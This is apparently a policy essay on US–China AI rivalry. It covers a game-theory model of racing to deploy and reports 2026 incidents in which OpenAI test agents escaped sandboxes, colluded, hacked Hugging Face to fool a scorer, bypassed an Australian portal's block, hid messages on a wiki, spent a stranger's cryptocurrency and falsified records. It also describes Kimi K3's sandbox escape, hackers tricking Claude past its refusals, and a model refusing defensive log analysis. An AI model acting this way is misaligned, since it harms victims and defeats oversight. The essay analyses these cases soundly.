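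Fedasiuk proposes sanctions for fraud, aimed at laboratories that extract capabilities covertly and on an industrial scale, without penalizing the technique itself. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened something similar in July. One advantage is that the government would have to prove misconduct by a particular company. But if sanctions made it illegal for Americans to use that company's models, the engineers would lose them, as they would under a ban. The proposal also does not address security, since an honestly trained model is just as hard to recall once people have downloaded it.

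The only firm restriction so far is narrow. On 19 October the Department of Homeland Security made public a late-July order requiring civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, and other companies' products built with its models, from their systems. One of its stated reasons is that DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the authorities could access American data. That is a good reason not to use DeepSeek's own app, but a weaker reason to ban a product that runs DeepSeek's weights on a server in the United States. In Global Times' *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*, the analyst Ma Jihua predicts that Washington can keep the models out of its own agencies but can't stop them spreading elsewhere. That seems right, because anyone can download open weights.

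### Does rivalry make both sides deploy too early?

Many people argue that neither country can risk waiting for better safeguards, because the other won't wait. Suppose each country either deploys its agents now or waits until they have proper safeguards. The payoffs below are invented to illustrate the argument, and each pair lists the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

| | No accident loss | Shared accident loss of 1.5 |
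|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Only the United States deploys | 4, 1 | 2.5, −0.5 |
| Only China deploys | 1, 4 | −0.5, 2.5 |
| Both deploy | 2, 2 | 0.5, 0.5 |

If China waits (the middle column), the United States gets 4 by deploying and 3 by waiting. If China deploys, the United States gets 2 by deploying and 1 by waiting. The United States therefore does better by deploying whatever China does, and the same is true for China. Both deploy and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use a nearly identical table in *Against racing to AGI* to set out the reasoning of people who favour a race, before arguing against it.

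The right-hand column adds the assumption that unsafe agents cause accidents that hurt both countries, whoever deployed them. Each country's expected loss is 1.5, which could come from a 10% chance of a disaster that lowers its payoff by 15. If China waits, the United States now does better by waiting (3) than by deploying (2.5). If China deploys, the United States does better by deploying (0.5) than by waiting (−0.5). Both waiting and both deploying are now stable outcomes, and each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

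If p is the probability that the other side waits, waiting is worth 3p − 0.5(1 − p) and deploying is worth 2.5p + 0.5(1 − p), so waiting is better when p is above two thirds. A government that sees a fifty-fifty chance of the other side waiting will deploy, even though it would rather both waited. Assurance between the two therefore matters a great deal, because an inspection or a reliable exchange of information could change the outcome without changing what either side wants.

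The result depends heavily on the size of the accident loss and on how bad it is to be the only one who waited. If the accident loss is 1 or less, waiting is never the better choice. If it is 3, a one-in-three chance that the other side will wait is enough to justify waiting. In the table, being the only one who waited is 2 points worse for a country than both waiting. If a government believes that falling behind would be a catastrophe, and we replace the 1 in the middle column with −4, it needs to be about 92% sure that the other side will wait before it does the same. So the case for racing depends largely on whether being second would be that bad.

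The example also treats each country as a single player, although companies decide when to release most agents. The best Chinese models trail by months, so an American laboratory's closest competitor is usually another American one. If that competition rushes a release, an agreement with Beijing would not relieve the pressure, and only domestic rules could slow the release down.

The evidence that rivalry affects the debate about rules is stronger than the evidence that it has sped up the release of any particular agent. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), by a law professor at Peking University, documents how American officials and companies cite China when they oppose regulation. In 2025, for example, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The House of Representatives passed the ban, but it never became law.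 These examples do not show that a company released an agent it would otherwise have held back. Several measures used in the rivalry slow deployment. Limits on chip sales to China, for example, reduce the number of agents Chinese companies can run.

### Is a lead the best protection?

Those who favour racing mostly expect AI to advance beyond today's office agents to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes their reasoning as the dominance doctrine. On this view, once AI can do AI research by itself, the leader's systems improve faster than anyone else's, so even a small lead keeps growing. The leader can then develop weapons that overwhelm every rival's defences. If this is right, being second is a catastrophe,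 and waiting makes sense only for a country that is nearly certain its rival will wait too.

Some also argue that a lead makes safety easier. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an influential advocate of this view, wrote in 2024 that a country comfortably ahead can use part of its lead to make its systems safe, while one in a close race has no time to spare. Racing may even help safety research, because researchers learn most from studying the most capable models.

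Abiri counters that leads in AI don't last because software spreads quickly. By Abiri's figures, the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. In 2026, Chinese systems are still only months behind. This is consistent with the dominance doctrine, which predicts that the gap will start to grow only once AI runs the research. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic could be an early sign of this, but published comparisons, which cover only released models, do not yet show China falling further behind.

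Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that a race brings dangers of its own. Either side could lose, and the fear of losing could lead a government to attack first. Both sides would also have less time to learn how to control what they were building, and more reason to keep their safety research secret. They also question Aschenbrenner's plan, because a country that is ahead has to choose to use its lead to work on safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration cares to. I find this their strongest objection, because it holds even if the lead is real.

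Finally, they doubt that there is a race at all. They see no sign, at least in public, that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that American-linked sources created and promoted almost all of that story. They also take the H200 sales as a sign that Washington isn't racing consistently. Beijing's handling of the same chips fits their view, since a government rushing to build AGI would be unlikely to leave 600,000 of them in Hong Kong. But it might if it expected a long contest and wanted its own chip industry for the later stages. Some Chinese companies are also interested in AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective.

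Rendall and colleagues warn that the belief in a race could be self-fulfilling. Even if China isn't racing now, it may feel that it has to once it concludes that the United States is. In the worked example, each side would lower its estimate of the probability that the other will wait, and both would deploy once their estimates fell below two thirds.

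## What happens when an agent acts outside its limits?

The accidents in that worked example were invented, but real ones happened in the summer of 2026. Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another American company's systems. An OpenAI agent also got into an Australian government website, and the Australian government learned of it about twelve weeks later. A Chinese model, Kimi K3, escaped from a test environment but did not attack anyone. The damage was modest each time, but the OpenAI cases would still worry a diplomat because people took so long to work out what had happened.

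### The Hugging Face intrusion

In early July OpenAI started a round of ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Tens of thousands of agents took part at once. They worked in sandboxes, and OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards so that they wouldn't refuse to carry out attacks. Some of them reached the internet despite the sandboxes. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the internal systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets.

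*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the best outside account. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, two of them from METR and the third from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI going through the records. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, or one every twelve seconds, according to The Decoder.

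The agents took passwords and other credentials, some internal data and four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also used four accounts on other companies' services. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face saw no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. Tampering there could have spread the harm to many companies.

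OpenAI had missed several warnings. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June staff traced an alert from a monitoring tool to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' activity knocked an internal service offline. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incidents did not yet know how much the agents were communicating.

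Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. It stopped the intruder and published a notice on 16 July, and it had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its own models were involved. Hugging Face didn't then know which model had powered the attack, Fortune (2026) reported. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. It began to suspect its own agents only after an alert on 19 July about a different group of agents breaking into OpenAI's systems. It made the connection on 20 July and told Hugging Face, then went public the next day.

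The attack was public for four days before OpenAI knew it was responsible. This was a loss of control by the broad definition, since OpenAI could not stop something it had not noticed.

### Why the agents did it

In its first statement, OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test and said they had gone to Hugging Face to get the answers. Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents attacked because of the test, but they think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The test makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved as instructed, so an agent given one of them can give up or cheat. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent.

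The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical. They took part anyway, generally because the results would help other agents.

Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, blames how agents are trained. In a September essay quoted in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), he argues that when a scoring program misses a cheat, it gives the usual reward, which makes the agent more likely to cheat the same way again. If he is right, any laboratory that trains agents with automated scoring could have this problem, whether in Hangzhou or San Francisco.

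The agents sought access to Hugging Face to pass a test, and these events do not show them seeking power for its own sake. The attack tailed off on 12 July, when many of the runs had ended and the stolen material had proved of little use for fooling the scorer. But the agents did gain a great deal of access in pursuit of a trivial goal.

The evidence is limited. OpenAI and the investigators agreed to leave out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. They found errors in its work and say they can't rule out that it misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that the agents had falsified, in what seem to have been small experiments.

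### A Chinese model helps with the investigation

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 log entries to analyze. It first gave them to a leading American commercial model, which refused. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the model's safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to TechNode (2026), a news site that covers Chinese technology, Hugging Face ran the model on its own machines, so the logs and the stolen credentials never left the company.

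TechNode found it ironic that an American model had attacked an American platform and that another American model had been unable to help. A commentary on the Chinese portal NetEase cites the case as evidence that Western safety rules have side effects. It also says that GLM-5.2 guided the containment and did a final audit of the code, which goes well beyond the log analysis that Hugging Face described.

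Some Americans drew much the same lesson. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, saw no reason to stop American models from doing tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Sacks also used the affair to accuse the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. The programmer Simon Willison was more concerned about defenders, and Willison (2026) called the episode the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. Washington was considering restrictions on open-weight models at the time, and TechRadar's *In a twist of irony* says the breach reignited that fight.

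The refusal delayed Hugging Face when it was under pressure. But attackers can also use GLM-5.2 to read attack code, so the episode is a poor argument for removing the limits altogether. An alternative is to vet users. After the incident, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, which gives approved defenders more help from its models. That works for organisations an American company is prepared to approve. A hospital in Chengdu probably wouldn't be approved, given that Anthropic would not let a Chinese think tank use Mythos, so the hospital's security staff would have good reason to keep a copy of GLM-5.2.

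### The Medicare portal

The statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, gives researchers aggregate figures on health spending. An OpenAI agent was using it to look up public spending on medicines. When the portal blocked some of its requests, the agent got around the block and reached non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* dates the breach to 18 June. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives 18 July, which would cut the delay to just under eight weeks.

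OpenAI found the breach during the review it began after the Hugging Face case. On 10 September it notified Australia by email to a government department's generic address. Officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. Australia's own security agencies had not detected the breach. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate had published a notice about the Hugging Face case, apparently unaware that an OpenAI agent had already been inside an Australian system.

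Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", and the information has since become public, but the political reaction was strong. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations. He also complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay and the way the news had arrived. The government closed the portal, set up a taskforce, and said an inquiry would consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges.

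Australia is a close American ally, and it got a confession, a briefing and a phone call with the person in charge. If the portal had belonged to China's health ministry and Chinese security staff had found the intrusion first, they would have seen a program connected to a leading American AI company ignore a refusal and open files that were not public. Spying would have been the obvious explanation, since states hack each other. If Beijing had instead learned of it from an email twelve weeks later, the delay would have looked like a cover-up, and Beijing would have had little reason to take OpenAI's word that the agent was only looking for statistics. Any warning line between the two governments would also depend on companies noticing such incidents and reporting them promptly.

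### Kimi K3 leaves its sandbox

On 5 August Frontier Security, an American cybersecurity research company, announced that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped from a sandbox. The sandbox used free software from Britain's AI Security Institute, but Frontier ran the test independently, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The model did not try to break into any websites afterwards. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, attributes the escape to a network misconfiguration.

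UK AISI says users can adapt its sandbox tools to each test, and that more capable models and riskier tests need a more secure set-up. An escape from one set-up therefore does not mean that the model could escape a stricter one.

The institute and its American counterpart had already tested how well Kimi K3 could carry out cyberattacks, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model was well behind the leading American models but ahead of GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did not block offensive work. The model also completed a simulated attack on a company network. The agencies concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone had directed it and given it a way in, but TechInformed points out that the simulation had no defenders trying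 to stop it.

These results are worrying mainly because of misuse. Anyone can download Kimi K3 and ask it to attack something, and it will probably try. The results are much weaker evidence of how often the model oversteps when nobody has asked it to. OpenAI's agents did far more damage, but they were more capable, there were tens of thousands of them, and their safeguards were deliberately reduced, so the incidents don't show whether American or Chinese models are less likely to overstep unasked. Finding out would require giving both the same tasks, in the same sandbox, with the same safeguards.

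### Who reports incidents

Most of what the public knows about agents exceeding their limits comes from the United States, and much of it from OpenAI. On 16 September the company published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six case reports. Misalignment is the industry's word for a model acting in ways its developers did not intend. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, any employee can flag a case, but technical staff decide whether to publish it. Forlini reports that by 16 October the list had 19 entries, mostly from May and June, and that OpenAI had generally taken months to discover or disclose them. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from an unnamed government website that had initially blocked it. In another, a model paid for something with a stranger's cryptocurrency after reasoning that the funds were "effectively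 abandoned".

OpenAI says its list of incidents is incomplete and does not show how often they happen. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* notes that outsiders exposed some cases first. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to leave each other messages. When moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others, according to researchers whose findings Fortune (2026) reported in September. OpenAI had known about the wiki but did not disclose it because, it said, it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already described. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company in November, citing 80 incidents. That is about four times as many as OpenAI had listed a month earlier, though the state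 may be counting events that OpenAI's criteria exclude.

An American company's account of an incident can be checked against what victims, researchers, journalists and prosecutors have found. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases from many sources. It lists 44 in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and 25 of those also involved some deception.

Much less is public about Chinese incidents. The Kimi K3 escape became public because an American company announced it, and the fullest public testing of the model's cyber abilities came from the British and American governments. A Chinese company might report an accident to regulators but not to the public, so a lack of public reports is not evidence that nothing went wrong or that anything was concealed. An American official who infers concealment, or a Chinese official who concludes from OpenAI's long list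 that American agents are the dangerous ones, is mostly comparing how much each country publishes.

Open weights make the gap harder to close. OpenAI found many of its incidents by searching its own records of training and testing. Moonshot could do the same for agents it runs itself, but it has no records of what happens on other people's computers. When a downloaded copy of Kimi K3 acts outside its limits, the report has to come from whoever is running it or whoever it affects.

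## How are agents used in spying between the two countries?

Since late 2025, American companies have described several campaigns in which hackers they link to China directed AI agents against foreign governments and businesses. These agents were following instructions, unlike the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government website without being told to. Most of the evidence for these campaigns comes from companies that sell AI models or security software, which have some interest in making the threat look new. Much less is public about American agencies, although President Trump has said openly that they spy on China.

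### The Claude Code campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. A group that Anthropic believes is sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to attack technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, closing accounts as it found them and warning the organisations affected.

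The group had about 30 targets, and few of the attacks worked. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of break-ins, and Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks* puts the number at up to four. None of the successful attacks was on the American government, though Anthropic wouldn't say whether the group had targeted any part of it.

People chose the targets. They also had to deceive Claude about the purpose of the work, because Anthropic trains it to refuse attacks. Groups of agents then explored the networks, looked for weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. A person had to approve the first break-in, the use of stolen passwords to move further into the networks, and the final choice of which data to take. In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and the person for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that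 agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

Anthropic based that percentage on the number, pace and pattern of requests, but it did not publish the calculation. Such a measure overstates the machine's role, because even an ordinary program that tries ten thousand passwords performs nearly all the actions in an attack, while the person who started it makes the important decisions. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reports the doubts of security specialists. Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else does. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers weren't inventing anything new. Ars Technica also asked what use the automation was if so few attacks succeeded.

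Anthropic had also left out most of the technical detail others needed to check its account. In Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations* (2025), Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, asked how the company knew the group was Chinese. Anthropic had cited the digital infrastructure the hackers used and other clues. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the attribution "unfounded speculation".

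Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up, such as passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

Tentler's doubt looks weaker a year later, because several organisations with no model to advertise have described much the same division of labour between agent and person. The doubt about the percentage still holds, because even if an agent did 90% of the actions, we know little about how well the attack would have gone without the person.

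### ARTEX

The next large campaign used software that anyone could download. ARTEX appeared in July 2026 on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Like OpenClaw, it is scaffolding without a model, so the user connects one, sets a goal, and lets a team of agents plan and carry out the steps. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, identified its developer as the Chinese engineer Li Puhua, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026). ARTEX was meant for penetration testing, in which organisations have experts attack their systems to find weak points. The developer withdrew the code on 8 October after reports of abuse and denied responsibility for crimes committed with it.

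By then other people had copies of ARTEX. In November the Chinese security company ThreatBook claimed ownership of it and began selling a commercial version. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) notes that Microsoft does not link ThreatBook to any attacks.

The American security company CrowdStrike has tracked a hacking group that it calls Vapor Panda and links to China since 2021. On 17 October the group began using ARTEX, and in 11 days it targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries on several continents, telephone companies, and 19 American organisations in fields such as semiconductors, defence and nuclear energy. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* that the agents ran mostly on DeepSeek, with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike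 could not identify.

CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told the news site CyberScoop that a hacker at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, whereas ARTEX could exceed 1,500, according to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026). That is about 38 times as many, but agents try many things that lead nowhere, so the number of targets is a better guide to what the group gained. All the activity came from a single ARTEX controller, which targeted an average of about 18 new organisations a day.

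A person still directed the campaign. CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which an operator, writing in Chinese, told the agents what to look for and stepped in at decision points. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator supplied an agent with access data that had leaked from the organisation in 2022 and 2024. Starting from this data, the agent quickly read officials' email and then reached the internal network.

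### Did the hackers get into nine organisations or 140?

News reports give very different victim counts for this campaign, all of them from CrowdStrike. The company told CyberScoop that about 140 targets, or 70%, were compromised, counting both confirmed cases and those where it had moderate confidence in the evidence of a break-in. In its own report, CrowdStrike confirmed that the hackers had been active inside nine organisations after getting in. These nine are the firmest cases among the 140, so the two numbers are consistent.

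The true number is probably between them. Nine is almost certainly too low, because a security company sees most on machines that run its own software, and in one case the operator told the agents to find machines without CrowdStrike's software. The larger count could be too high if it relies on the agents' own records. Researchers at Check Point, another security company, studied ARTEX control panels and found that the agents still fail and hallucinate successes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (2026).

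Microsoft attributed another campaign in October to Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state, which used ARTEX after an attack on the software company ConnectWise. According to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026), the hackers tried to get into more than 2,250 of ConnectWise's customers, and the security company Huntress found at least 162 compromised. This campaign led to similar confusion, with some accounts saying the hackers gained access to all of the customers they targeted.

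| Campaign | Targets | Confirmed break-ins | Confirmed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, September 2025 | about 30 | up to 4 | up to 13% |
| Storm-0940, October 2026 | over 2,250 | at least 162 | about 7% |
| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | over 200 | 9 (about 140 with suspected cases) | about 4% (about 70% with suspected cases) |

The companies counted in different ways, so the shares are only roughly comparable. But the hackers got into more organisations because they targeted many more, and nothing in the confirmed cases suggests that agents succeed more often than they did in 2025.

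### How much can the agents do alone?

Check Point found that agents run large-scale attacks with little human input for a few hundred dollars. In iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group says there is no evidence yet of hacking with no person involved. The two claims are compatible, since a person who spends only ten minutes choosing a target and approving the results still directs the attack.

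Zorz also describes a case from the Russian security company Kaspersky. Chinese-speaking hackers broke into educational institutions in Africa and Latin America by hand, explored for about a day, and then did nothing for two weeks. Once they installed an agent, it secured its foothold within two minutes and spent five hours mapping the network. It took three or four days to gain control of the main administrator accounts. Kaspersky did not link the hackers to a government.

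Hackers using agents have so far relied on existing methods. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, said on 30 November that attackers with such tools use the same methods against the same weaknesses, but faster and on a larger scale. This helps intelligence services considerably, because they have a limited number of skilled hackers. With agents, an experienced operator can oversee many break-ins at once, and a beginner can attempt some that used to require an expert.

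The drawback for spies is that agents attract attention. In one Storm-0940 attack, Microsoft counted more than 151,000 failed attempts to sign in, with a peak of 2,900 a minute. According to Help Net Security, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says that these tools "trade stealth for speed" and are therefore easier for defenders to spot. Detection matters more to a spy who wants to read a ministry's email for years than to a thief who needs an hour inside a bank's network, so agents currently seem better suited to wide searches than to long, quiet surveillance. The British agency warns that this could change once developers design such tools for stealth.

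### From a rented model to a downloaded one

Anthropic discovered the 2025 campaign because Claude runs on servers that Anthropic controls. The company could inspect the requests, close the accounts and warn the targets. It could also see how the hackers divided the work, which is why so much is known about the approval points. The hackers had to get past Claude's refusals and then lost their accounts.

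No provider can do any of this once hackers run a downloaded open-weight model on their own machines. Dakota Cary of the security company SentinelOne told Infosecurity Magazine that China's open-weight models are "running well beyond anyone's oversight". According to Microsoft in Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026), ARTEX works with almost any model, so no single provider's safeguards limit it and no single company's data shows everything it is doing.

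CrowdStrike has not established whether Vapor Panda ran DeepSeek's models on its own machines, which is possible because DeepSeek publishes its weights, or paid to use them on DeepSeek's servers. If the group used DeepSeek's servers, the company could in principle have seen the attacks, although it answers to Beijing and not to Washington. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* raises the possibility that the group ran the models itself to save money, since one attempted break-in used about 1.4 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). American companies could not have cut off the DeepSeek agents in either case.

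The move to Chinese models is also incomplete. In mid-2026 the security company Deepwatch described suspected Chinese state hackers who used DeepSeek for reasoning and Claude Code to carry out the actions. They broke into government systems in Thailand, Taiwan and Afghanistan, and scouted American agencies. British and American testers put the best Chinese models several months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability, so attackers still have a reason to use American models when they can get them. Some attackers charge their use to other people's accounts. Amazon found ARTEX agents stealing the keys that customers use to reach AI models, then using those keys to pay for further thefts.

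But low prices and weak safeguards often seem to matter more to attackers than ability. The FBI examined ARTEX installations controlled by attackers and found that Chinese models were the most common, with DeepSeek's Flash models well ahead. It attributed this to the models' balance of ability and low cost, and to their lack of visible safeguards when users present an attack as a test. If so, stricter controls at Anthropic and OpenAI will keep their own models out of some attacks, but will also push attackers towards models that American companies can't monitor.

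Investigators then have to rely on evidence from the victims' networks, or on mistakes the attackers make with their own equipment. They often find this evidence later than a provider would, and it is less useful for identifying who gave the orders.

### The breaches of American agencies

On 24 November The New York Times and the news site Nextgov reported that hackers had allegedly used ARTEX against the CIA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the spy agencies. Hours later, Microsoft named two Chinese state groups as ARTEX users (Greig 2026, *Microsoft*). One was Salt Typhoon, which American agencies blame for breaking into at least nine telecommunications companies in 2024.

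On 4 December, American officials told The New York Times that hackers linked to China were probably behind the breaches, which also affected the Agriculture Department and the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police use across the country. According to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), the officials were quite confident of the link to China in the breach of the system used by the CIA and other spy agencies. That system holds no secrets, since analysts use it to study publicly available information.

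It is still unclear how much harm the hackers did. India TV News' *CIA, FBI systems allegedly breached by China-linked hackers using AI tool* reports that investigators don't know whether the hackers reached sensitive information or mainly probed the networks. An American official told the Associated Press that the CIA breach involved no classified information and that the problem had been fixed, according to Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm*. At the Agriculture Department, officials ordered a reset of all database passwords, according to internal emails published by Nextgov and cited in Head Topics' *US Officials Link China-Backed Hackers to AI-Driven Attacks*. Staff there lost access to systems that track farm loans.

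By 5 December no American agency had publicly named China. The CIA declined to comment. CISA said in a 30 November notice, covered in MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*, that it had responded to numerous incidents involving such tools at federal agencies, but it did not name the agencies or a country. The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on 13 November but did not connect it to these breaches. The attribution therefore rests on unnamed officials, though they spoke to a newspaper with a long record of reporting on American intelligence.

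According to LB.ua's *NYT* (2026), their view is based on the hours when the hackers were active and the kinds of networks they chose. Both are reasonable clues, but neither is conclusive. Several countries share China's working day. An agent can also run overnight, so the hours of activity may show only when the software was running, unless investigators can identify when a person stepped in. The choice of networks is stronger evidence, since few criminals would want a system for analysing public information, though other governments might.

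The use of ARTEX is weak evidence of who was responsible. Microsoft has also seen North Korean state groups and a criminal group using it, and South Korean police arrested seven people over a series of thefts carried out mostly with it. A government that treated a Chinese tool running a Chinese model as proof of a Chinese operation could blame the wrong country, with serious consequences in a crisis.

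Trump played down the subject in a Fox News interview shortly before a November summit in China, saying, "We spy on China, they spy on us," and adding that the Americans were probably better at it. The interview came before the 4 December story, though some reports present his remarks as a reply to it.

### Beijing's denials and American hacking

China denies the accusations. After The New York Times' report, its embassy in Washington said that China opposes hacking and cracks down on it, and accused others of using cybersecurity to smear the country. The Straits Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* also quotes the embassy's call for new international rules on AI and cybersecurity. The embassy did not suggest who else might have broken into the agencies.

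The Chinese government accuses the United States of doing the same and worse. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, said it had solid evidence that the US National Security Agency had attacked the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's official time. Foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian raised the case again in August 2026, after the American authorities seized internet domains that they said Chinese state hackers were using, and said that Washington had never responded. *China rejects US cyber smear; experts, firms expose persistent US APT attacks* (Feng, 2026) quotes Lin's charge that the Americans were positioning themselves to disrupt the centre. Many American experts say similar things about Chinese hackers in American infrastructure. Feng's article appeared in Global Times, a state newspaper, so it is good evidence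 of Beijing's position but not of what the National Security Agency did.

Lin was talking about hacking in general, but Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has raised the danger of American AI more directly than any other Chinese official. According to Outlook India, Chen warned in September 2026 that Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber and similar American models might endanger the computer systems that China's essential services depend on, and called for stronger AI security. The companies designed these models to find and fix weaknesses in software, but attackers could use them too. In that warning, Chen did not accuse anyone of having used them against China.

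The fear is understandable, since American agencies could presumably get Mythos far more easily than the Chinese think tank that Anthropic turned away. Americans might say that a spy chief like Chen has every reason to exaggerate a foreign threat, and Beijing says the same about American accusations.

The United States has said publicly that it wants to use agents in this field. In its cyber strategy, quoted by CyberScoop, the FBI promises to "rapidly adopt agentic AI in ways that securely scale defense and disruption". Disruption can include action against hackers' own systems, such as the seizure of domains in August. The strategy is only a plan, and it covers a law enforcement agency, not the foreign intelligence agencies that would be most likely to break into Chinese networks.

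No well-documented public case shows an American agency using an AI agent to spy on China. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened. Anthropic, Microsoft and CrowdStrike publish what they find about Chinese operations, partly because it helps sell their products, but no company has the same reason to expose an American one. If the National Security Agency ran an open-weight model on its own computers, no provider could see what its agents were doing, and China would have to rely on the same sort of clues that American officials now use.

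## Could agents start or worsen a military crisis?

In peacetime, a government that blames the wrong country for a break-in usually has weeks to discover its mistake. In a military crisis it may have hours, and both the American and Chinese armed forces want AI that speeds decisions up. Any judgment about whether agents could start or worsen such a crisis is still a forecast, based on what the two militaries are building, on accidents and break-ins from calmer times, and on simulations in which AI models play national leaders, which are the most dramatic but least reliable evidence.

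### What the two militaries have and what they plan

In a memo dated 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered seven AI projects at the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (Department of War, 2026). One of them, Agent Network, develops agents for managing battles and advising commanders, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". (A kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it.) Hegseth also wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and told officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which was the problem with the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

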